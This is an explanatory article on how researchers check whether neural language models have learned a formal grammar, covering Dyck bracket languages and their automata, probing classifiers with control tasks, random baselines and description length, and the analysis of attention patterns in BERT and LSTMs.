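# Probing classifiers, attention analysis and automaton extraction as ways to verify what grammar a language model has learned

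## What it means for a language model to have learned a grammar

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, given the text so far. Modern ones are neural networks, and the English they write is mostly grammatical. It is hard to check whether they have learned the grammar of English, partly because nobody has a complete grammar of English to compare them with. Researchers therefore also train small models on artificial languages whose rules they know exactly. A network trained this way may follow those rules, approximate them, or follow other rules that give the same answers on the test strings.

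Researchers have tried several methods of telling these cases apart. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the grammar from the network's internal vectors. They can inspect the network's attention patterns, which show which earlier symbols it draws on at each point. They can extract an automaton, a simple machine that imitates the network. They can also change the network's internals and observe how its output changes, and in some cases they have rewritten the whole network as a readable program. These methods do not all address the same question, because "the model learned the grammar" has more than one meaning.

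### Formal languages and automata

A formal language is a finite or infinite set of strings over a finite alphabet, with exact rules that determine which strings belong to it. For example, the strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s form a language, as do the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

The simplest machine for deciding membership is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. The automaton reads a string from left to right, moving at step t to the state q<sub>t</sub> = δ(q<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), where x<sub>t</sub> is the t-th symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. *Query Learning of Advice and Nominal Automata* (2024) uses the standard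 term "run" for the sequence of states it passes through. A language is regular if some DFA recognises it. The language of strings with an odd number of 1s is regular, and its DFA needs only two states.

A context-free grammar consists of rewriting rules, each of which expands a single symbol regardless of the symbols around it. The rule `S → aSb`, together with a rule that erases S, generates the strings in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. No DFA recognises this language, because it would have to keep an unlimited count. The record of which rule expanded which symbol gives each string a tree structure.

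The usual test case is the Dyck languages, which contain the strings of correctly balanced brackets. With round and square brackets, the grammar is `X → (X)X`, `X → [X]X`, and a rule that erases X. These languages are important in the theory because Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed that every context-free language can be constructed from a Dyck language and a regular one. Human sentences, however, do not nest without limit. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep, and they introduce a depth-limited version called Dyck-(n,k). It is the set of balanced strings with n types of bracket and at most k brackets open at once. The depth limit makes the language regular but keeps the nesting.

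### Dyck-(2,2), an automaton with eight states

With two types of bracket and a maximum depth of two, one only needs to remember which brackets are still open, and in what order, while reading a string. That list is a stack. An opening bracket goes on top, and a closing bracket must match the one on top and removes it. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed.

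There is one empty stack, two stacks with one bracket and four with two, which gives seven states. An eighth, the dead state, covers every string that already violates a rule. The full automaton is shown below, where R is an open round bracket, S is an open square bracket, and the outermost bracket is written first.

| State | Brackets open | after `(` | after `[` | after `)` | after `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
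| E | none | R | S | D | D |
| R | round | RR | RS | E | D |
| S | square | SR | SS | D | E |
| RR | round inside round | D | D | R | D |
| RS | square inside round | D | D | D | R |
| SR | round inside square | D | D | S | D |
| SS | square inside square | D | D | D | S |
| D | dead state | D | D | D | D |

E is both the start state and the only accepting state. The string `([])` takes the automaton through E, R, RS, R and back to E, so it belongs to the language. The string `([)]` has one opening and one closing bracket of each type, but its run is E, R, RS, D, D: at the third symbol the stack top is square and the closing bracket is round. A program that merely counted each type of bracket would let this string through. `((()))` also fails, since its third opening bracket exceeds the permitted depth. (Hewitt and colleagues count nine states for the same language, because they add an end-of-string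 symbol and a separate accepting state that follows it.)

Eight states fit in a small table, but the number of states grows quickly with n and k, because Dyck-(n,k) has 1 + n + n² + … + n<sup>k</sup> possible stacks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses 10,000 training strings from Dyck-(20,10), which has nearly 11 trillion possible stacks. Its models still scored at least 98.2% at closing brackets that had opened ten or more positions earlier, so they cannot have learned a separate entry for each state.

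### When two prefixes share a state

A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s explains why there are eight states and not six. Call two prefixes u and v equivalent if, for every continuation w, uw and vw are either both in the language or both outside it. A language is regular exactly when this relation divides prefixes into finitely many classes, and the smallest DFA for the language then has one state per class. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), a thesis on recurrent networks, bases its notion of equivalent prefixes on this correspondence.

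In Dyck-(2,2), the prefixes `(` and `(())(` are equivalent because both leave one round bracket open, so any continuation that completes one also completes the other. The prefixes `((` and `[(` are not equivalent, but a test of only the next symbol can't distinguish them, since `)` is the only legal next symbol after either. A test of the next two symbols can, because `))` completes the first prefix and `)]` completes the second. All eight states are necessary because the sequence of brackets that exactly closes one stack closes no other, and no continuation completes a string in the dead state.

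The same reasoning shows why no DFA can check that a string has equal numbers of a's and b's. The prefixes a, aa, aaa, ... all need different completions, so there are infinitely many classes. Hewitt and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a lower bound on memory. If a network stored two different full stacks as the same vector, it would have to permit the same closing brackets after both, which would be wrong for one of them.

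### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a vector of numbers, its hidden state. In the simplest version the update is

h<sub>t</sub> = σ(W h<sub>t−1</sub> + U x<sub>t</sub> + b),

where x<sub>t</sub> is now a vector that stands for the current symbol, W, U and b are numbers that training adjusts, and σ squashes each result into a fixed range. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control what the network keeps and what it erases. The resemblance to a DFA is close, since everything the network retains about the prefix has to be in its running state. On real hardware it even *is* a finite automaton, if a huge one: d numbers stored with p bits each can take at most 2<sup>dp</sup> values.

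A transformer processes the string in a series of layers instead of keeping such a running state. Each layer computes a vector for every position, and "hidden state" here means the vector at one position after one layer. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head assigns weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern, to the current and earlier positions, then takes the weighted average of the information stored there. Because attention gives each position access to the whole prefix, a transformer does not have to compress the past into a single vector as a recurrent network does.

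Both kinds usually learn by next-token prediction, in which training raises the probability the network gives to the symbol that actually came next. The network's final step gives every symbol a probability above zero, so taken literally, it can generate any string. To define the model's language more narrowly, Hewitt and colleagues choose a cutoff ε and count only the strings in which every symbol had a probability of at least ε, a set they call the model's truncated support. Suppose a model of Dyck-(2,2) in state R gives the illegal `]` a probability of 0.002 and each legal symbol at least 0.1. A cutoff of 0.01 excludes the illegal symbol, but a cutoff of 0.001 allows it, so the "language of the model" depends in part on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

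In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) prefer to train the network as a recogniser, which reads a whole string and outputs yes or no. They argue that the classical theory concerns recognisers and that next-token experiments resemble it only informally. This is a fair objection to much earlier work, but a fixed cutoff gives a generating model an exact language and suits the models people use.

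### Three claims

On the weakest reading, "the model learned the grammar" describes only behaviour and means that the network accepts, or generates above the cutoff, exactly the strings of the language. This is a claim about the language rather than its grammar, since different grammars can generate the same strings. The rules `X → XX`, `X → (X)`, `X → [X]` and erasure generate the same balanced strings as the grammar given earlier, but they assign more than one tree to `()()()`. A set of accepted strings therefore can't determine which grammar generated it. For human speakers, what Robert Matthews calls the "received view" requires more than behaviour. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* discusses, this view holds that to know a language is to know the system of rules that is its grammar.

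A second reading, the state claim, is that some fixed function maps the network's hidden state after any prefix to the DFA state for that prefix. Hewitt and colleagues designed recurrent networks by hand and proved that the claim holds for these networks. The networks store each open bracket in its own slot of the hidden state vector, so the stack can be read from the vector. For 100,000 types of bracket and a depth of three, their LSTM design needs 150 units, while a design with one unit per state would need about 10<sup>20</sup>.

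Whether correct behaviour implies that a network's states encode the DFA state depends on the architecture. If a recurrent network behaves perfectly on all strings, the Myhill-Nerode argument shows that two prefixes from different classes cannot leave it in the same state. The DFA state can therefore be recovered from the network's state, although the function that recovers it may be complicated. This does not follow for a transformer. After `((` and after `[(`, the vector at the last position only has to lead to the prediction `)`, so it could in principle be identical in both cases, because the transformer can still attend to the outer bracket at later positions.

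On the strongest reading, a network has learned a grammar if its computation follows a parsing procedure, such as pushing and popping a stack. Behaviour alone doesn't show which procedure a network uses, because several can recognise the same language. A network could recognise Dyck-(2,2) with the eight-row table, with a stack, or by checking depth separately and then deleting adjacent matching pairs until nothing is left. With only one type of bracket, a counter is enough.

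Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, sorts research on what models know about syntax into behavioural, probing and interventional studies, which is close to this division. Automaton extraction mainly addresses behaviour. It produces a DFA, for example by querying the network with the L* algorithm, which can be compared with the true DFA. Probes address only the weaker half of the state claim, because the network may not use a property that can be decoded from its hidden states. Attention patterns bear on the procedure because they show where information could be moving. Intervention tests whether a state or a step affects the output. Decompilation rewrites the network as a program, proposing a whole procedure that can be run alongside the network and compared with it.

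### What a test score leaves open

Accuracy on a finite test set does not settle even the behavioural claim, first because different languages can agree on every string in the set. For example, the language that agrees with Dyck-(2,2) on every string of up to 40 symbols and contains nothing longer cannot be separated from Dyck-(2,2) by any test set of strings up to length 40. Butoi and colleagues point out that any finite training set allows infinitely many extensions to longer strings, and that which one a network learns reflects its architecture's inductive bias. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that, for a fixed length, a large enough model could memorise a lookup table.

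Trained networks can fail on strings longer than those they were trained on. Butoi and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500, with about equal numbers of legal and illegal examples. On Dyck-(2,3), the simple recurrent network averaged 95%, the LSTM 91% and the transformer 70%, where guessing would give 50%. When they used somewhat longer strings to select the models and took the best of 40 runs, the simple recurrent network reached 100% and the transformer 82%. Altabaa and colleagues later found that transformers solved bracket strings of depth four at every length up to 256 when trained and tested at the same length. Transformers trained on lengths up to 32 did not stay accurate up to length 256, even with a search over 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding (the scheme for representing each symbol's position).

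The choice of test strings matters as much as their length. Of the 1,048,576 strings of length 10 over the four brackets, only 512 belong to Dyck-(2,2), so a recogniser that rejects everything is right on more than 99.9% of random strings. Butoi and colleagues therefore made half of their illegal examples by editing legal ones, usually in only a few places. The transformer had most trouble with strings one or two edits away from a legal one, where telling legal from illegal depends on applying the rules.

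Tests of a single next symbol are weaker still. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the street map serves as the DFA. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and a probe recovered the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The researchers then applied a test based on the Myhill-Nerode condition, checking whether the model allowed the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. Scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.50, where a perfect model gets 1. When the researchers forced the model trained on shortest paths to take the legal turn it rated least likely at 10% of steps, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. These results count against the state claim as well as the behavioural one, since the model behaved inconsistently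 despite the probe's high score.

A test set drawn from the language also contains no string that has entered the dead state, so a perfect score doesn't show what the model does there. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings of a's followed by equally many b's, then gave them prompts in which an a follows a b, which no continuation can make legal. An ordinarily trained model still balanced the two counts in 43.7% of cases. Two other models, given extra training on such prompts with either helpful or misleading completions, reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently from it. We therefore can't tell from test loss whether a model of Dyck-(2,2) has anything that corresponds to state D.

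Even perfect behaviour on every possible string would not show which procedure a model uses. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that transformers can also process Dyck languages with attention patterns that look nothing like a stack, so two transformers could agree on every bracket string and still compute their answers differently.

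## The case for probing classifiers

Two networks can agree on every string and still compute their answers differently, so anyone who wants to know what a network has learned has to look inside it. Probing is the most direct way to do this. A researcher chooses a property that the grammar determines at every position, such as the number of open brackets, then runs the trained network on strings and records its hidden states. Without changing the network's weights, the researcher trains a small classifier to predict the property from these states and tests the classifier on strings it has not seen.

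Probing takes little compute, because one pass over the strings gives the hidden states of every layer, and the classifier may have only a few hundred parameters. It also works on any architecture that produces vectors. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) developed their hypotheses on LSTM models and then tested them unchanged on a transformer.

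A probe also tests a specific, falsifiable claim about the network's internal state. For example, a probe for the outer bracket can show whether a network distinguishes `((` from `[(`, which its next-symbol predictions can't show.

### Linear probes for depth and stack top

The standard choice is a linear probe. For a property with K possible values and a hidden state h of d numbers, it computes

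p(value | h) = softmax(Ah + b),

where A is a matrix with K rows and d columns, b is a list of K numbers, and softmax turns the K scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe predicts the value with the highest score, so the boundary between any two values is flat. If such a probe succeeds, the network has already arranged its hidden states so that a weighted sum is enough to tell the cases apart. For a network with 64 numbers in its hidden state, a probe for depth in Dyck-(2,2) has three values to choose from and 3 × 65 = 195 parameters.

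The correct labels come from the automaton. Here they are for six prefixes:

| Prefix | State | Depth | Stack top |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | R | 1 | round |
| `((` | RR | 2 | round |
| `[(` | SR | 2 | round |
| `(()` | R | 1 | round |
| `[()` | S | 1 | square |
| `[()]` | E | 0 | none |

Depth and stack top together sort the seven live states into five groups, because RR and SR share both labels, as do RS and SS. These groups are enough to predict which symbols may come next. Supporting the claim about the full state requires a third probe, for the outer bracket.

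Even a perfect score can mean less than it seems to. After an opening bracket, the stack top is simply the bracket just read, so the probe only needs the current symbol. Depth is easier still. Every symbol changes the depth by one, so in a legal prefix of Dyck-(2,2) the depth is always 1 after an odd number of symbols. After an even number, it is 2 if the last symbol was an opening bracket and 0 if it was a closing one. A transformer receives both the symbol and its position as input, so a depth probe could score 100% on this language although the network had kept track of nothing. (With a depth limit of three the shortcut fails, since an odd position then allows depths 1 and 3.)

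The informative cases are pairs like `(()` and `[()`. Both prefixes have three symbols and end in `)`, but the stack top is round in the first and square in the second. A probe can separate them only if the vector at the third position carries information about the first bracket. A failed probe is weaker evidence against a transformer than against a recurrent network, since a transformer can still attend to the first bracket later. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that depth, distance and stack top are all decodable from transformers trained on Dyck-(20,10), although the three features differ in their causal roles.

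### The structural probe

Depth and stack top are single labels, but a grammar assigns a whole tree to a string. Hewitt and Manning designed a probe that tests for the tree directly. They used English sentences with known dependency trees, in which every word except the root is attached to the word it depends on. The distance d<sub>T</sub>(i, j) between words i and j is the number of edges on the path that joins them.

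The probe consists of one matrix B, which maps each word's hidden state into a new space. The squared distance between words i and j in that space is

d<sub>B</sub>(i, j)² = (B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>))<sup>T</sup> (B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)).

Training adjusts B to minimise the average of |d<sub>T</sub>(i, j) − d<sub>B</sub>(i, j)²| over all pairs of words in a sentence, summed over the sentences. Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because it worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason to expect this. If each edge of a tree is a unit vector at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words joined by a path of m edges is exactly m. A second version of the probe trains B so that the squared length of Bh gives a word's depth below the root, which shows which end of each edge is the parent.

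To recover a tree from the predicted distances, Hewitt and Manning connected the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance. With BERT-large, a transformer trained on English text, 82.5% of the links matched the true tree, compared with 77.0% for ELMo, an LSTM model. Linking each word to the next one gave 48.9%, and an untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's word vectors gave 59.8%. The trees needed only a small part of the vector space, as increasing B beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in the larger models, brought no further gain.

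This supports a stronger claim than separate labels would, because a single linear map has to fit the distances between every pair of words in every sentence. However, *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* found that a more traditional parser with the same small set of parameters recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected a more powerful probe to parse better. They were testing one strict hypothesis about geometry, and a better parser doesn't refute it. The parser's lead does show that the 82.5% score doesn't measure everything the hidden states contain about syntax.

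### Control tasks and selectivity

The comparison with a parser raises the possibility that the grammar is in the probe rather than in the model. If the hidden states merely preserve the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A transformer could store only the raw prefix `[()`, and a probe that had learned to match brackets would still predict the correct top of the stack.

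To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a second task with meaningless answers. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as one of 45 types such as noun or adjective. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. No linguistic regularity can help with this, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, the results were as follows:

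| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two larger probes are almost equally good at real tagging, but the one with 1,000 hidden units predicts meaningless tags nearly as well as real ones, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered the probe's accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

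Hewitt and Liang also looked at the errors. In names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe was less prone to. They suspect that the larger probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" as separate features and combined them. If so, ELMo may never have represented the combined category.

A simple probe may miss some of what a model encodes. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, while a bilinear one, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%. Some information about trees may therefore be present in a form that no linear method can recover. When a linear probe fails, it shows that the property isn't linearly decodable, but it doesn't establish that the property is absent.

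Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, came to doubt this after two results that seemed contradictory. Instead of adding a classifier, they placed a learned series of vectors before each sentence and had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, output the tag itself. When they reset GPT-2 to random weights, the method identified only 13.1% of the real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, so the learned vectors clearly could not do the task alone. Yet with the trained GPT-2, the method scored 74.5% on the control task, higher than either of two conventional probes, which would make it the least selective of the three.

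They resolved the conflict by running the control task on the randomised GPT-2 as well. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for their own method, from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one. Because accuracy depended on the network's training, the probe alone can't have been responsible for it. Training evidently makes it easier to tell words apart, which helps with random tags too.

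The rejoinder is correct, and Hewitt and Liang's own figures offer some support for it, although their effect runs in the opposite direction to Li and colleagues'. Their linear probe scored 75.7% on random tags with an untrained LSTM layer, compared with 71.2% with the trained one. The direction probably differs because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors beneath the LSTM layer, while Li and colleagues randomised everything. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is too powerful or that the network keeps word identity easy to read. Selectivity is most useful for comparing classifiers on the same hidden states, because the readability of word identity then stays constant.

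### Stack depth in counter languages

In 2025, Utkarsh Tiwari, Aviral Gupta and Michael Hahn trained transformers to predict the next symbol in four formal languages, then probed the hidden states for stack depth at each position. The simplest language was Dyck-1, which has one type of bracket. The other three were Shuffle-k languages, whose strings interleave k separate Dyck-1 strings, each with its own type of bracket. The string `([)]` is illegal in Dyck-(2,2) but belongs to Shuffle-2, because the round and square brackets each balance separately. A machine for Shuffle-k needs k counters, or equivalently k stacks that each hold one type of bracket.

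*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) lists the selectivities that Tiwari and colleagues found with linear probes: 48.8 points for Dyck-1, 68.7 for the first stack of Shuffle-2, 83.6 for the first stack of Shuffle-4 and 85.8 for the second stack of Shuffle-6. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the Shuffle-6 probe must have been right at least 85.8% of the time and its control at most 14.2%. The Dyck-1 probe's accuracy could be anywhere from 48.8% to 100%, so the rise in selectivity from one language to the next might reflect better probes or weaker controls.

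These numbers are not comparable with the 26 points for part-of-speech tagging, though they look far better, because the two controls differ. Singh describes training the control probe on randomly perturbed depth labels and scoring it against the true ones. Memorising the perturbed labels doesn't raise that score, so the score doesn't measure how much the probe can learn by itself. It may also be an easy baseline to beat. Singh used strings of up to 50 symbols, in which each of six bracket types would occur at most about eight times on average. Depths are therefore mostly small, and always guessing the most common depth would probably be right more than 14.2% of the time.

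Hewitt and Liang's original control wouldn't work here either. Dyck-1 has only two symbols, and any probe that can tell them apart could learn a random label for each, so control accuracy would be close to 100% and selectivity would be zero or below. A useful control would have to assign random labels to something more numerous, such as whole prefixes.

Part of the probing result follows from correct behaviour alone. Singh trained a one-layer transformer whose linear output layer marks every legal next symbol, and it made no errors on the validation strings. A closing bracket is legal exactly when the corresponding depth is above zero, so the output layer is itself a linear probe for zero against non-zero depth. A separate probe showed that the exact depth is also linearly decodable, although the network doesn't need it for its next prediction. Singh then showed that removing this probe's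 main direction from the hidden state ruined the output.

These experiments test less than the word "stack" implies. A stack that holds only one kind of bracket is equivalent to a counter, because its depth describes it completely. Showing that a network tracks the order of brackets requires probing for the top of the stack in a language with more than one kind of bracket, such as Dyck-(2,2).

### Networks that have learned nothing

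A probe might also recover depth from a trained network's hidden states because of the network's architecture rather than its training. An untrained transformer's attention is typically close to uniform, so each head roughly averages the symbols read so far. In Dyck-1, the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is the depth divided by the number of symbols read. A probe might therefore recover a good deal about depth from a network with random weights. A control task on the trained network cannot rule this out, because it does not measure what a probe would recover from an untrained one.

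The remedy is to run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model. Hewitt and Manning used a similar baseline, an untrained LSTM layer, on which their probe scored 59.8%, compared with 82.5% on BERT.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, argues for making this comparison a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. Probes can produce similar false positives. In a fully randomised BERT, a simple probe did better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive.

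Their test trains the same probe on B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of earlier probing result. In the film-review task, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The input word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the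 difference was clear by the last layers.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that much of what a tagger needs is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training has added, which is usually what people mean when they ask what a network has learned. Resetting every weight in the random copy tests the whole trained network, while keeping the input vectors, as in the geography experiment, isolates the layers above them.

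Méloux and colleagues note that a task whose answer isn't linearly decodable from the input would be a useful contrast. Formal languages can supply such tasks. In Dyck-(2,2), for example, `(()` and `[()` end in the same symbol at the same position, so neither feature distinguishes them, and a researcher can restrict the test to pairs like these. Random attention still carries some information about the earlier brackets, so the untrained copies remain necessary, but they should score much lower than in English tagging.

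### Description length

Accuracy also ignores how much effort the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in the shortest possible message. If the labels are easy to predict from the hidden states, her message can be very short.

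In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first t<sub>1</sub> labels without any compression, which takes log<sub>2</sub> K bits each when there are K possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total is

L = t<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> K − Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(block i + 1 | its hidden states),

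where p<sub>i</sub> is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label that the probe thought likely adds few bits, and a surprising one adds many.

Sending uncompressed labels for 1,000 positions in Dyck-(2,2) where the stack top is either a round or a square bracket takes 1,000 bits. If 100 labels are enough to train a probe that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 from then on, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. If a probe on another network's hidden states needs 500 labels to reach that point, the total is about 507 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the stack top is much easier to find in the first network's hidden states.

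Voita and Titov also used a second version, variational coding, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well and pays for every bit of precision they need. It replaces the usual training loss with

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E<sub>θ∼β</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | h<sub>i</sub>).

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights θ that both sides agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far β has moved from α and gives the code length of the probe. The second term is the code length of the labels y<sub>i</sub>, given the hidden states h<sub>i</sub>. The two codes gave similar results.

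Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. By accuracy alone, ELMo would seem to encode the random tags better. But the description length, measured with an online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, so the higher accuracy required a much longer code. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

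Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a related tagging experiment, the first layer of ELMo reached 97.8% accuracy with a code length of 192 kilobits, while a version with random weights above the input layer reached 95.7% with 294 kilobits. The random network still did much better than the input layer alone, which needed 462 kilobits, so mixing in the neighbouring words at random helps. Studies that measure description length therefore still need a random baseline.

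The corrections can also disagree with each other. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer was more selective than its first for part-of-speech tagging (31.4 points against 26.0), although slightly less accurate. Voita and Titov found that the first layer had the shorter code (96 kilobits against 115). Selectivity is lower when a layer makes word identity easy to read, while the code length for the real tags is not adjusted for this. Which layer "better represents" a property therefore depends on the measure. Description-length probing remains in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an implementation with the same two codes.

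### Variables that nobody labelled

These checks apply to a property the researcher has already chosen. Someone who labels only depth and stack top in Dyck-(2,2) won't learn whether a network separates RR from SR, however selective the probe is. If all the probing strings are legal, no hidden state has the label D, and the probe can't show whether the network represents the dead state.

A probe's labels come from the researcher's grammar, and the network may follow a different one. The taxi-route transformers of Vafa and colleagues had high probe scores but behaved inconsistently. Whatever they were tracking overlapped heavily with the street map, and a probe for intersections could detect only that overlap.

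Two variables can overlap completely. On legal prefixes of Dyck-(2,2), for example, the depth can always be worked out from the current symbol and whether its position is odd or even. A probe trained to predict depth is therefore also trained to predict the value worked out from symbol and position, and no improvement to the probe will show which one the network computes. A network might also recognise the language by marking matched pairs of brackets as deleted. A depth probe could still succeed, since the unmarked brackets are the open ones, but nobody would find the marks without first thinking to label them.

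## The case for reading attention patterns, and the proof that many patterns work

A probe can only test for a variable that somebody has thought to label. Attention patterns need neither labels nor a trained classifier, because a transformer computes them every time it processes a string. An attention head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three trained matrices, W<sub>Q</sub>, W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>V</sub>, to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is

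α<sub>ij</sub> = exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>l</sub> exp(q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>l</sub>),

and the head's output at position i is

o<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>j</sub>.

The dot product q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> is the attention score. In a model that predicts the next symbol, the sums run over the current position and the earlier ones.

The best argument for reading these weights is that the network uses them, whereas it never uses the output of a probe. If α<sub>ij</sub> is zero, the head carries nothing from position j to position i, and if it is close to one, the head's output at i is almost exactly v<sub>j</sub>. Suppose a head at the third symbol of `[()` puts nearly all its weight on the first. A probe might have found "square" in the vector at the third position. The attention pattern also shows where the head got its information, and in which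 layer, so it is evidence about the network's procedure as well as its state.

### Heads that track syntax in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 attention heads in a version of BERT. They treated each head as a ready-made classifier that predicts, for each word, the other word that gets the most weight. They compared these predictions with the dependency trees of newspaper sentences. Their baseline guessed the word at a fixed offset, such as the next word, using the best offset for each relation.

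| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads follow particular relations strikingly closely, given that BERT was not trained on dependency trees. But no single head covers all of syntax, and for some relations the best head is only slightly better than always picking the word at a fixed offset. Clark and colleagues also trained a classifier that combined the weights of all the heads with information about the words, and it attached 77% of words correctly. This classifier is also a probe, but it did substantially better on the trained network than on a BERT with random weights above its input vectors.

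They also found that a large attention weight can have little effect. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. They measured how strongly the model's loss responded to small changes in each weight, and from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator barely affected the loss. They suspect that a head attends to the separator as a way of doing nothing when the relation it tracks doesn't apply.

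### Whether attention explains a prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. They mostly studied bidirectional LSTMs with an attention layer that averages the hidden states.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in output when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, probably because an LSTM's hidden state at one word can carry information about all the others. The same problem arises in the upper layers of a transformer, where a weight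 on a position is not simply a weight on the symbol there.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping a text classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, they found weights that were close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. The main exception was the medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably reveal the diagnosis.

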